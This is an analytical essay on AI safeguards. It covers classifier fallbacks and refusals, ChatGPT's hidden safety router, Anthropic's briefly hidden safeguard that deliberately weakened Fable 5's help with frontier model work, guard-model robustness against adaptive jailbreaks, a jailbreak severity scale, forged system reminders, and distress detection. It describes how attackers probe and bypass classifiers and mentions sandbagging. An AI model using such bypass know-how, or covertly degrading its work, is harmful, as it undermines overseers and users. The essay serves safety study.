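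A mistaken refusal can also cost the customer money. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, since September 24, 2026, customers have paid for refusals in three categories even when they arrive before any output: biology, frontier model development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic chose these categories because it measures few false positives in them. In other categories, customers pay for a refusal only if the model has already begun to reply. The charge may also discourage people from probing the classifiers, because free refusals let them test messages without paying.

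Fallback is less disruptive than refusal, but the user still loses whatever the stronger model would have added. Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks that a model carries out through a command line, gives one measure of the loss. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3% and switched to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its attempts. Mythos 5, which is the same model without the cyber safeguards, scored 88%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%.

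If each switch had only replaced Mythos 5's average result with Opus 4.8's, Fable would have lost about 1.1 points (20.9% × 5.3) instead of 3.7. The stronger model may have a larger advantage on the flagged tasks, or changing models partway through a task may itself lower the score. Chance could also explain some of the difference. Switching models can lose information. When a conversation moves from Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, to another model, the API removes Fable's recorded reasoning.

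A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay about the model's release, described a debugging conversation that mistakenly fell back from Fable to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 didn't recognise the technique the commenter asked about. When the commenter asked again in a new chat, Fable recognised it and went on to find many bugs in the project.

Users can't always tell what caused a fallback. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from DeepLearning.AI, the checks on Claude Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including memory, files, search results and connected tools. Any of these can set off the classifier, so the cause may be a web page the user never opened. Opus 5 sends flagged cybersecurity exchanges to Opus 4.8, though less often than Fable 5 does.

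### Reminders that only the model reads

An operator can give the model extra instructions instead of replacing it. Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes the April 2026 instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, which list six reminders that Anthropic might send during a conversation. Judging by their names, five concern images, cybersecurity, ethics, intellectual property and long conversations, and the sixth is a general warning. Anthropic sends a reminder when a message triggers a classifier or some other condition is met. It adds the long-conversation reminder to the end of the user's message to help Claude remember its instructions.

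Claude's instructions are to follow that reminder if it is relevant and otherwise continue normally, so the model can correct a false alarm. If a novelist's forty-message discussion of a plot triggers the reminder, the novelist may notice no change. But the same discretion also allows the model to ignore a reminder it needed.

Because the reminder appears inside the user's message, users can write text that looks like a reminder from Anthropic. To guard against this, Anthropic states in the system prompt that it will never send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions or conflicts with its values. If Claude follows this rule, a forged reminder can make it stricter but not more permissive.

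The passage doesn't mention notifying the user, so someone who gets a guarded answer may not know that a reminder contributed to it. Publishing the system prompt reveals that the mechanism exists, but the disclosure is incomplete. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, a newer version of the page, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which is used in some chats with web search turned off.

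Notices beside a reply are meant for the user and do not change the reply. One example is ChatGPT's suggestion to take a break during a long session, and a later section covers notices with helpline details. Harmless users can ignore a notice more easily than any other intervention, but users who need it can ignore it too.

### Acting on the account

Some misuse is visible only across many requests, so Anthropic requires all traffic to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability to be kept for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It says it will use the data only for safety, which includes finding false positives and new attacks. Harmless users therefore give up some privacy even if no classifier ever flags them.

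A ban can also affect people who did nothing wrong. A company that resells access to Claude may serve thousands of customers through one account, and a ban prompted by one customer would cut off the rest. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let such a company identify the customer behind each request. Anthropic can then restrict or ban that customer alone, and the company can look up which customers are restricted.

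### ChatGPT's safety router

Safety routing means sending a message on a sensitive subject to a different model thought better suited to it. On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking. This would happen whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI said that in its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

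On September 27, users reported that ChatGPT was switching models without telling them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). He wrote that OpenAI had started testing a safety router, which might switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". He said that the router decided separately for each message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

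Some users concluded that the router reacted to far more than distress. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges and the ChatGPT technical data showing which model had answered. Lex had named the assistant Nexus. The standard GPT-5 answered "Distil that last reply for me", but "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to a model labelled gpt-5-chat-safety. A question about how Nexus's opinion differed from the language model's also caused a switch.

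Lex calls the evidence "irrefutable", which is too strong for 48 exchanges from one self-published test. The technical data is good evidence that the switches happened, but it doesn't show why. The two requests to shorten a reply differ in both the praise and the name. They also came at different points in the conversation, and earlier messages may have influenced the router. Still, neither message shows any sign of distress, so the test suggests the router sometimes acted on harmless affection.

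Lex also accuses OpenAI of contradicting its announcement. That charge is weaker, because OpenAI had given acute distress as one example of a sensitive conversation and had not promised to limit itself to such cases. But few readers of the announcement would have expected thanking the assistant to count as sensitive.

Users complained partly about the choice of model. According to The Decoder, many had grown attached to the older GPT-4o and found GPT-5 cold when it came out, so a switch to GPT-5 in the middle of a personal conversation could replace the voice they had chosen. Others said the router was patronising and applied something like a child-safety rule to adults. Lex argued that paying customers weren't getting the product they had selected.

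OpenAI had a reason to move some such conversations away from GPT-4o. The Decoder recalls that an update in spring 2025 had made the model so flattering that it affirmed destructive emotions, and that OpenAI had rolled the update back. A more careful model might well serve a person in crisis better, even if that person would have preferred GPT-4o. But that doesn't justify switching models for someone who is merely pleased with an answer. To judge whether switching does more good than harm, outsiders would need to know the share of messages switched and the share switched by mistake. Neither the announcement nor the quoted part of Turley's statement gives those figures.

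These reports all come from the first days of a test. OpenAI has since released several generations of models, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, so the reports don't establish how often ChatGPT switches models now or what triggers a switch.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its launch post said that requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one) would go to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic promised to tell users every time this happened.

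A fourth safeguard, the hidden one on frontier model development from the previous section, appeared only in the 319-page system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reproduces the original wording, which included an estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Those averages understate how much the safeguard would have affected the people concerned. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of it (0.03 / 0.1) would have received weakened help. The share would be lower if they were heavy users, but a team that builds training systems could still have triggered the safeguard every day.

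Anthropic restricted this work because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but those terms do little to stop a company willing to break them.

Researchers objected within hours. Goldman quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so AI would still advance but with a greater imbalance of power. Nathan Lambert made a narrower objection in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He thought Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters, though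 they were frustrating, and asked why it hadn't used one for AI research too.

Late on June 10, Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests about frontier development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those about cybersecurity. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it explained that it had originally hidden the safeguard because a visible one "can be probed" and so has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic now called this the wrong tradeoff.

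The revised system card describes the old safeguard as a modification of Claude's capabilities while it was running, and refers to the version that Anthropic "launched", so the safeguard seems to have gone into use, if only for a day or two. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which Anthropic treated as possible distress in the model. Anthropic found no increase in apparent distress with the version it released.

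### The argument over disclosure

Anthropic's case depends on the claim that help with frontier model development is dangerous enough to withhold. Howard disputed this, and Willison wanted the company to drop the whole category. But even if Anthropic was right to withhold the help, that wouldn't justify doing so in secret, and Lambert's main complaint would still apply.

Keeping a classifier's flags secret probably slows attackers down, because it denies them clear feedback. Attackers who automate jailbreaks send many versions of a prompt, see which ones are flagged, and build on the rest. If the flags are hidden and a failed attempt just looks like a mediocre answer, they have to judge the quality of every answer, which is slower and less certain. A well-funded lab could still compare large numbers of answers, though Anthropic might notice so many suspicious requests.

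*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* accepts most of this but asks why, if secrecy works better, Anthropic used visible safeguards for cyberattacks, which seem more dangerous. The company's explanation suggests that secrecy saved time. Anthropic had been running visible classifiers for some time and had extended them for Fable, but the frontier-development safeguard was new, and making it robust enough to be visible would have delayed the release. On this account, the case for secrecy weakened as the visible safeguard improved.

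Anthropic also argued that a narrow hidden safeguard would affect fewer harmless users. That may be true, but each hidden mistake can do much more harm. If a visible safeguard wrongly flags ten requests and each user loses five minutes taking the question elsewhere, the total loss is 50 minutes. A hidden safeguard that wrongly flags only one request could still do more harm if that user spends a day on an experiment based on deliberately poor advice.

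Hidden errors are also harder to correct. Users who see a mistaken fallback can report it, and developers can use the reports to improve the classifier. With a hidden safeguard, Anthropic would have had to find the mistakes itself, and outsiders couldn't have noticed if the safeguard slowly expanded to more subjects. After the change, one commenter on the essay saw Fable switch to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The answer was good enough that the commenter wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice.

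Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible might bring more false positives at first. By September 24, it had measured few enough false positives in frontier development, among other categories, to charge for refusals. Anthropic gave no figure, and customers can't check the measurement, but it suggests that a visible safeguard could become fairly precise within about three months.

Anthropic's system card described what the safeguard would do and roughly how often, which is more than many companies would have revealed. But users who read only the launch post would have believed they would always receive a notice. Those who read the system card knew that some answers were deliberately made worse, but not which ones. The uncertainty also affected people the safeguard never touched. The essay's author and friends in AI safety research couldn't tell whether their work fell within its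 scope, and were reluctant to use Fable at all.

The harm to evaluators is harder to answer. If Fable did badly on a test that involved training a model, an outside tester couldn't know whether it lacked the ability or the safeguard had interfered. Anthropic could blame the safeguard for any result below its own published scores. The same problem affects research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A tester who found signs of sandbagging couldn't tell whether the model or its developer had caused them.

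When a fallback is visible, testers can report which models produced a score. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8" four points ahead of Opus 4.8 alone on its general index. That score reflects a mixture of the two models, which is also what a customer gets. A tester who wants to study Fable itself can separate out the tasks that fell back to Opus.

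The argument from feedback mostly doesn't apply to ChatGPT's router, because few people who write to an assistant about grief are trying to defeat a safeguard. OpenAI could have omitted a notice for a different reason, which is that people who learn that sad messages are sent to a less familiar model may start hiding their distress to keep the one they like. A notice might also offend people. Lex complained that by citing acute distress, OpenAI had implicitly labelled everyone it rerouted as a possible crisis case.

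A small label naming the model but not the reason for the switch would avoid the offence. People would still change how they write, but they did that when the switch was secret too, and were publishing lists of suspected triggers within a day of discovering the router. Telling users only when they ask, as ChatGPT did, helps just those who already suspect a switch.

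## Deliberate attack, and what several layers add

Most of the error rates given so far were measured on fixed collections of texts. An attacker, however, can reword a blocked request, try again and keep whatever works. A classifier's robustness is how well it performs against someone who adapts to it in this way, and it can be very low even when average accuracy is high.

Ordinary recall counts each harmful text in a test set once. For robustness, let s(x) be the classifier's score for a text x, τ the threshold and r a harmful request. Let V(r) be every version of that request that an attacker could find within a given budget of time and attempts, and that would still get a useful answer. Then

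robust recall = share of requests r for which s(x) > τ for every x in V(r)

A request counts as missed if any version of it gets through, so robust recall falls as the attacker gets more attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 18% for 20 attempts and 63% for 100. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed.

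Nobody can check every version of a request, so researchers estimate a classifier's robustness by attacking it. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 guard models on altered inputs. Some alterations were slight enough to occur by accident, and most of the guards failed on simple alterations. A single deliberately chosen token caused the guards to misclassify inputs 44.5% of the time on average. This average doesn't show how any particular guard performed, since two guards that failed 5% and 84% of the time would also average 44.5%.

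Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) show in *SoK* that a guard can perform well against typical jailbreaks and still fail against an attacker that adapts. They ran nine kinds of attack against Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with and without guardrails. On 1,000 jailbreak prompts that people had used in the wild, the reasoning guard GuardReasoner cut the success rate from 7.8% to zero. Against an automated attacker that adapted during the test, 92% of attempts succeeded with the guard and 91% without it. The guardrail that did best against this attacker still let 64% of attempts succeed, and 93% when it protected a different model.

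### Familiar prompts and unseen ones

Attackers also benefit from writing new prompts, because guards tend to do best on prompts that resemble their training data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the published prompts, 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones.

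Part of the drop in such figures comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the familiar prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the unseen ones are, so a guard that passes nearly everything scores much worse on the unseen set even if it is equally good at catching harm on both. Young's overall error rates make it possible to separate the two effects. The last three columns below describe harmful prompts caught and harmless prompts passed. The ranges allow for the ten harmless prompts in the unseen set, for which Young gives no separate results:

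| Guard | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, unseen | Harmful caught, familiar | Harmful caught, unseen | Harmless passed, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion weights) | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% | 91% |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% | 92% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8 billion) | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% | 88% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion) | 60.9% | 51.0% | about 59% | 47–55% | 64% |
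| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5 billion) | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% | 66% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% | 97% |

The larger Llama Guard 3 lost 26 points of accuracy on the new prompts but caught roughly a fifth of the harmful ones in both sets, so the drop is almost entirely due to the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard did get worse at detecting harmful prompts, catching nine in ten from the published collections but about a third of the new ones.

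The ranking also changed. Among the nine guards Young compares on both sets, Qwen3Guard dropped from first to fifth, and the smaller Llama Guard 3 rose from sixth to first. Young concludes that buyers should judge guards mainly by how well they generalise, and suggests the smaller Llama Guard 3 or Granite Guardian 3.2 for services that expect new attacks. That advice is hard to accept, because both guards failed to pass about a third of the harmless prompts, which would make them unusable as blockers on most services. The top three are also too close to rank, since with only 145 unseen prompts the margin of error is about 8 points either way.

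Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public test prompts but says the results can't prove it. Disagreement about policy may be another cause. One of the unseen prompts that the paper presents as hard to detect is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving access). Many policies would allow that question, so a guard that lets it through hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

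When Young changed only the format of the instructions, the smaller ShieldGemma's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's changed by about one point. Two guards sometimes answered the harmful request instead of giving a verdict, Nemotron in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. The user of a normal system wouldn't see that answer, because the software reads only the verdict. But the operator has to decide in advance what the software does when there is no verdict, and if it lets the message through, every such failure becomes a miss.

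All these prompts were new, but Young sent each one only once and didn't revise it after a failure. An attacker who adapts their prompts should therefore do at least as well.

### What a formal guarantee covers

Testing can reveal a classifier's failures but can't prove that it has none. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) try to prove that a classifier flags every input in a whole region. Nobody has a usable mathematical definition of "all harmful texts", so they define the region in terms of activations. Their classifiers turn a text into a list of numbers x, the activations, and then apply a final formula, σ(w · x + b), which has the same form as a linear probe. The region is a box with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each number.

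The lowest score in the box is easy to find. Each number adds wᵢxᵢ to the total, so the worst case takes the lower limit where the weight wᵢ is positive and the upper limit where it is negative:

z(min) = Σᵢ min(wᵢ × lᵢ, wᵢ × uᵢ) + b

If σ(z(min)) is above the threshold, the classifier flags every text whose activations fall in the box, including texts that nobody has written yet. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, the first between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, with w = (2, −1) and b = 1. Then z(min) = 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 + 1 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73, so the guarantee holds at a threshold of 0.5. If the second number could be as high as 4, z(min) would be −1 and the score 0.27, so there would be no guarantee.

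Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers and drew boxes around the activations of 10,000 toxic texts. They rotated the boxes to fit the data more tightly, and in some tests they used several small boxes instead of one large one. Every configuration failed for every classifier, including the one built on Llama 3.1 8B, which had caught all 100 harmful texts in an ordinary test and wrongly flagged only 3 of 100 harmless ones.

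The failures are less dramatic than they seem. Some of the texts used to draw the boxes had scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds, and any box that contains a text the classifier missed must fail. Running the classifiers on those texts would have exposed the same weakness. Only a pass would have given an operator information that testing could not. The boxes were also crude, and the single box for the GPT-2 classifier included many harmless texts, which a good classifier should score low.

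A looser version of the method replaces the boxes with bell-shaped distributions fitted to the harmful activations. It then calculates the probability that a text drawn from those distributions would score above the threshold. This probability was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT, a small older model. Lowering the threshold raised BERT's figure to 100%, but the classifier then also flagged 59 of the 100 harmless test texts.

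Even a perfect certificate would leave most of the problem unsolved:

- It covers only the last formula, not the many layers that turn a text into activations. An attacker who rewords a request moves its activations, perhaps out of the region, and the proof sets no limit on how far.
- It covers only the kinds of harm in the sample. Here that was toxic language, so it offers no assurance about weapons or self-harm.
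- A failing point in the box can't be turned back into text, so the developer learns that a gap exists but not which message fits through it.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

When it relaunched Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that making any model fully robust is probably impossible. Developers therefore have to work out which successful attacks matter, and Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they reach. A minor jailbreak reaches only the safety margin or a little beyond it. For example, the model might look for a software flaw that other tools can also find. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, such as writing one kind of exploit. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though experts were still looking for one.

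In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a more detailed scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Scores high | Scores low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | It speeds up even experts | Other available tools can do the same |
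| Breadth | On how many targets or tasks does it work? | Many kinds of attack | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work lies between the technique and a real attack? | It works on the first or second try | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It is already public | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

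The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They can raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak produced a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the technique becomes more dangerous when combined with others.

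A drawback of adding the scores is that it treats the axes as interchangeable. A technique that gives experts a major advantage but is obscure and narrow might score 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. A well-known trick of little value might also score 6, from 1 + 1 + 2 + 2. The first rating can be raised if it is too low, but the second can't be lowered if it is too high, so the scale errs towards caution.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or widespread it is. The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of logging software that came to light in December 2021. Assuming nothing else could find the flaw then, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing new and be rated CJS-0.

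A severity rating therefore needs a date, and it measures something different from robustness. An attacker who gets a worthless answer has still got past the classifier, and the same gap in the classifier could be serious in a model with abilities that no other model has. This distinction was central to a dispute between Anthropic and the US government the month before.

### The suspension of Fable 5

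Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. According to a source close to the company, Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and met no objection. On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

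The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and cited a national security threat without giving further details. At about 5:30 p.m., a White House letter placed both models under export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using them, including citizens of allied countries and people living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m.

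The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it lists for the exploit test, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the demonstration. Anthropic considered this a minor jailbreak that reached only routine defensive work. On the CJS scale, the capability gain would be zero or close to it.

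Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, agreed after Anthropic showed her the Amazon report. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. She said the researchers had asked the kind of question that defenders normally ask, and that models must be able to answer such questions for defence to keep up with attack. Another person familiar with the matter called the controls "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would now hesitate to release a powerful model without the White House's approval.

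A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the report as an isolated case. An official added that other models were not a national security threat because they did not reach the bar Mythos had set. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return to general release, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

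Anthropic has the better argument about the harm this jailbreak could do. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same demonstration, an attacker gains almost nothing by getting it from Fable. But the official's point about Mythos concerned the model's ability, and a comparison with weaker models doesn't fully answer it. A bypass that reaches only harmless work today is still evidence that the safeguard can fail, and Anthropic describes the model behind that safeguard as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. How worrying the bypass is depends on how much harder it would have been to reach harmful work. Anthropic's safety margin is meant to make that much harder, but the Amazon finding doesn't measure by how much.

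The finding hardly justified cutting off every user within a day, especially as Anthropic had told officials on the Friday that other models could do the same. Amazon's motives are unclear. It is a major investor in Anthropic, and a spokesperson said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

The dispute ended with a retrained classifier. On June 26, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It also says the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong.

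The 99% figure measures the classifier's recall on one known technique, not how well it would do against someone who changes the technique in response. The new classifier also prevents very little harm, since anyone can get the same work from weaker models, and it more often flags harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. The main benefit to users was regaining access to the model.

### When does a second layer help?

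Anthropic relies on what security engineers call defence in depth, in which several imperfect safeguards together make misuse difficult. How much a second safeguard adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. If one check reads prompts and another reads replies, and either can block, a harmful exchange gets through only if both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(prompt check misses) × P(reply check misses, given that the prompt check missed)

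Suppose a prompt check and a reply check each miss 10% of harmful exchanges. If their errors are independent, together they miss 10% × 10% = 1%. If the reply check misses half of the exchanges that the prompt check missed, together they miss 10% × 50% = 5%. If both miss the same exchanges, the reply check adds nothing. Each check on its own has 90% recall in all three cases, so an operator can't tell the cases apart without testing the checks together.

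Adding checks also increases false flags. If two checks each wrongly flag 1% of harmless exchanges and their errors are independent, together they flag 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, almost the sum of the two rates. More overlap would lower the total, but never below 1%. Four such independent checks would wrongly flag nearly 4%, and the added checks may not catch anything new. A cascade instead removes most false flags, but the miss rates of its two stages nearly add up.

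In tests by Wang and colleagues, the original Llama Guard added little protection to Llama 3 8B, which already refuses some requests. Without a guard, 23.7% of attacks succeeded on average across the nine kinds. Llama Guard, reading the prompts, blocked about 30% of all the attacks. If those blocks had been independent of the model's refusals, attack success would have fallen to about 17%. It fell only to 22.7%, because most of the attacks that Llama Guard blocked would have failed anyway.

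GuardReasoner did better, letting through 28.0% of attack prompts. If the model and the guard failed independently, the combined success rate would be 23.7% × 28.0%, or 6.6%. The actual rate was 13.5%, about twice as high, mostly because some kinds of attack tend to beat both layers. Doing the calculation separately for each of the nine kinds of attack and averaging the results gives 12.4%, close to the actual rate. The adaptive attacker beat the model 91% of the time and the guard 96% of the time, and it accounts for most of the combined failures.

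An average over nine kinds of attack gives each equal weight, but attackers can choose the one that works. For an attacker with access to the adaptive attack, the relevant figure for the two layers together is 92% rather than the average of 13.5%.

Adding a layer can also help attackers. SmoothLLM, which alters a prompt several times and compares the model's replies, raised the average attack success rate from 23.7% to 30.3%. The formula for two checks doesn't apply to safeguards like this, because they change the prompt instead of only judging it.

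These experiments test each guardrail together with the model's own refusals, but never two guardrails together. Young's results give indirect evidence of how guards would combine. On 291 prompts, at least seven of the ten guards failed. If each guard had failed on harmful prompts at its own error rate but independently of the others, this would have happened on only about 140. Guards from different companies therefore often fail on the same prompts, perhaps because their developers use similar training data. An operator who uses guards from three companies shouldn't expect a miss rate as low as the product of their individual miss rates.

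Layers are more likely to fail in different cases if they use different evidence, as the probe and the text classifier in Constitutional Classifiers++ do. Reading the reply as well as the prompt can also reduce false flags. In tests by Wang and colleagues, WildGuard flagged over 10% of a set of alarming but harmless prompts when it read the prompt alone, and under 5% when it read the reply too. But all of these checks work from a single conversation, so an attacker who controls it can influence all of them at once.

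### Accounts, identities and time

Monitoring across conversations comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it can limit what follows. In the example of an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt, a ban after 20 attempts instead of 100 lowers the chance of at least one success from 63% to 18%.

The attacker can recover the lost attempts by opening four more accounts, so a ban helps more when new accounts are harder to open. A ban also does little against a technique that works the first time. This is why ease of weaponization and discoverability matter on the CJS scale. Once someone publishes a jailbreak that took an expert weeks to find, the next person can use it in a single attempt, and the developer then has to change the classifier or the model. Anthropic has set up a programme for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks privately, and is forming a team to watch the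 main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start deploying temporary fixes as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

Action against accounts can also affect legitimate users. The biologist whose every session triggered Fable's classifier would look much like a persistent attacker in a simple count of flags. If an operator bans people based on that count, users whom the classifier repeatedly flags by mistake will lose their accounts, so someone has to check what the flagged messages contain.

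Verified access changes the question from what a message says to who sent it. Under such a programme, the developer checks a person or organisation in advance and then relaxes some safeguards for them. Take the earlier example of a request for administrator rights on a server, where 95 of every 100 senders are authorised testers and 5 are intruders. Suppose a verification programme approves 90% of the testers and, by mistake, 5% of the intruders:

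| | Testers | Intruders | Share of intruders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| Approved accounts | 85.5 | 0.25 | 0.3% |
| Other accounts | 9.5 | 4.75 | 33% |

At the earlier threshold of a 1% chance of harm, an operator that can't verify anyone has to block everyone. If it can verify users, it can help the approved accounts even though their messages are identical to the ones it blocks.

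The people left outside are worse off in one respect, because a third of the remaining senders are now intruders. The operator therefore has more reason to block the whole group, including testers who were refused approval or never applied.

Anthropic already divides its users in this way, for example by limiting Mythos 5 to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. In June, Americans lost access to Fable along with foreign nationals because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were which. When the government began to relent, organisations it could approve by name regained access first.

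Verification can't show what an approved person will do next. An employee may misuse an approved account, or an intruder may steal one. Approved accounts need closer monitoring than ordinary ones because their relaxed safeguards are less likely to stop a harmful request.

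## Users in distress and long emotional conversations

A person in distress usually isn't trying to get past a safeguard. They may want help with an essay and mention that they haven't slept. The operator has to notice signs of distress that the user didn't ask it to look for, and respond helpfully.

For users in distress, robust recall, which depends on the worst case, matters less than how often a guardrail detects distress across all the ways people talk about their troubles. These ways differ between groups. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a US survey in which men reported more anger attacks, substance misuse and risk-taking than women. When these symptoms were counted alongside the standard ones, 33.3% of men and 30.6% of women met the criteria for depression. A classifier trained only on the standard symptoms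 would probably miss more men.

Text is also weaker evidence of distress than of an attack. Instructions for a weapon are dangerous whoever wrote them, but distress depends on the state of the person writing. A nurse drafting a leaflet on suicide prevention and a patient in danger may use many of the same words. Even professionals who meet people face to face find it hard to judge who is at risk. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within 12 months of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk.

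Blocking can itself do harm, because someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts and gets no reply may feel abandoned. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of risk, contrary to clinical best practice. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested 15 models with the same 30 messages from a simulated user who was sliding into psychosis. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation at the last message instead of answering.

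### Five messages that pass one at a time

Suppose a student sends an assistant these messages over a week, all in one conversation:

- "Can you shorten this email to my tutor? I missed the seminar again."
- "What can I cook with rice and an onion? Haven't really eaten today."
- "Help me tell Priya I'm not coming on Saturday. Can't face people."
- "Summarise this chapter. I've read the first page five times."
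- "Is this paragraph OK? Sorry, slow today, awake since three again."

A friend who heard all five of these messages would ask what was wrong, because together they describe someone who is withdrawing, eating and sleeping badly, and unable to concentrate. Many healthy students write any one of them during exam season.

Software can combine such evidence with likelihood ratios. Let Lᵢ be how many times more common remark i is among people who need support than among people who don't. If the remarks are independent within each group, then

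odds after n remarks = starting odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Suppose that 2% of users in similar conversations need support, which gives starting odds of 1 to 49, and that each remark has a likelihood ratio of 3:

| Remarks counted | Odds | Probability that the user needs support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| 1 | 3 to 49 | 6% |
| 2 | 9 to 49 | 16% |
| 3 | 27 to 49 | 36% |
| 4 | 81 to 49 | 62% |
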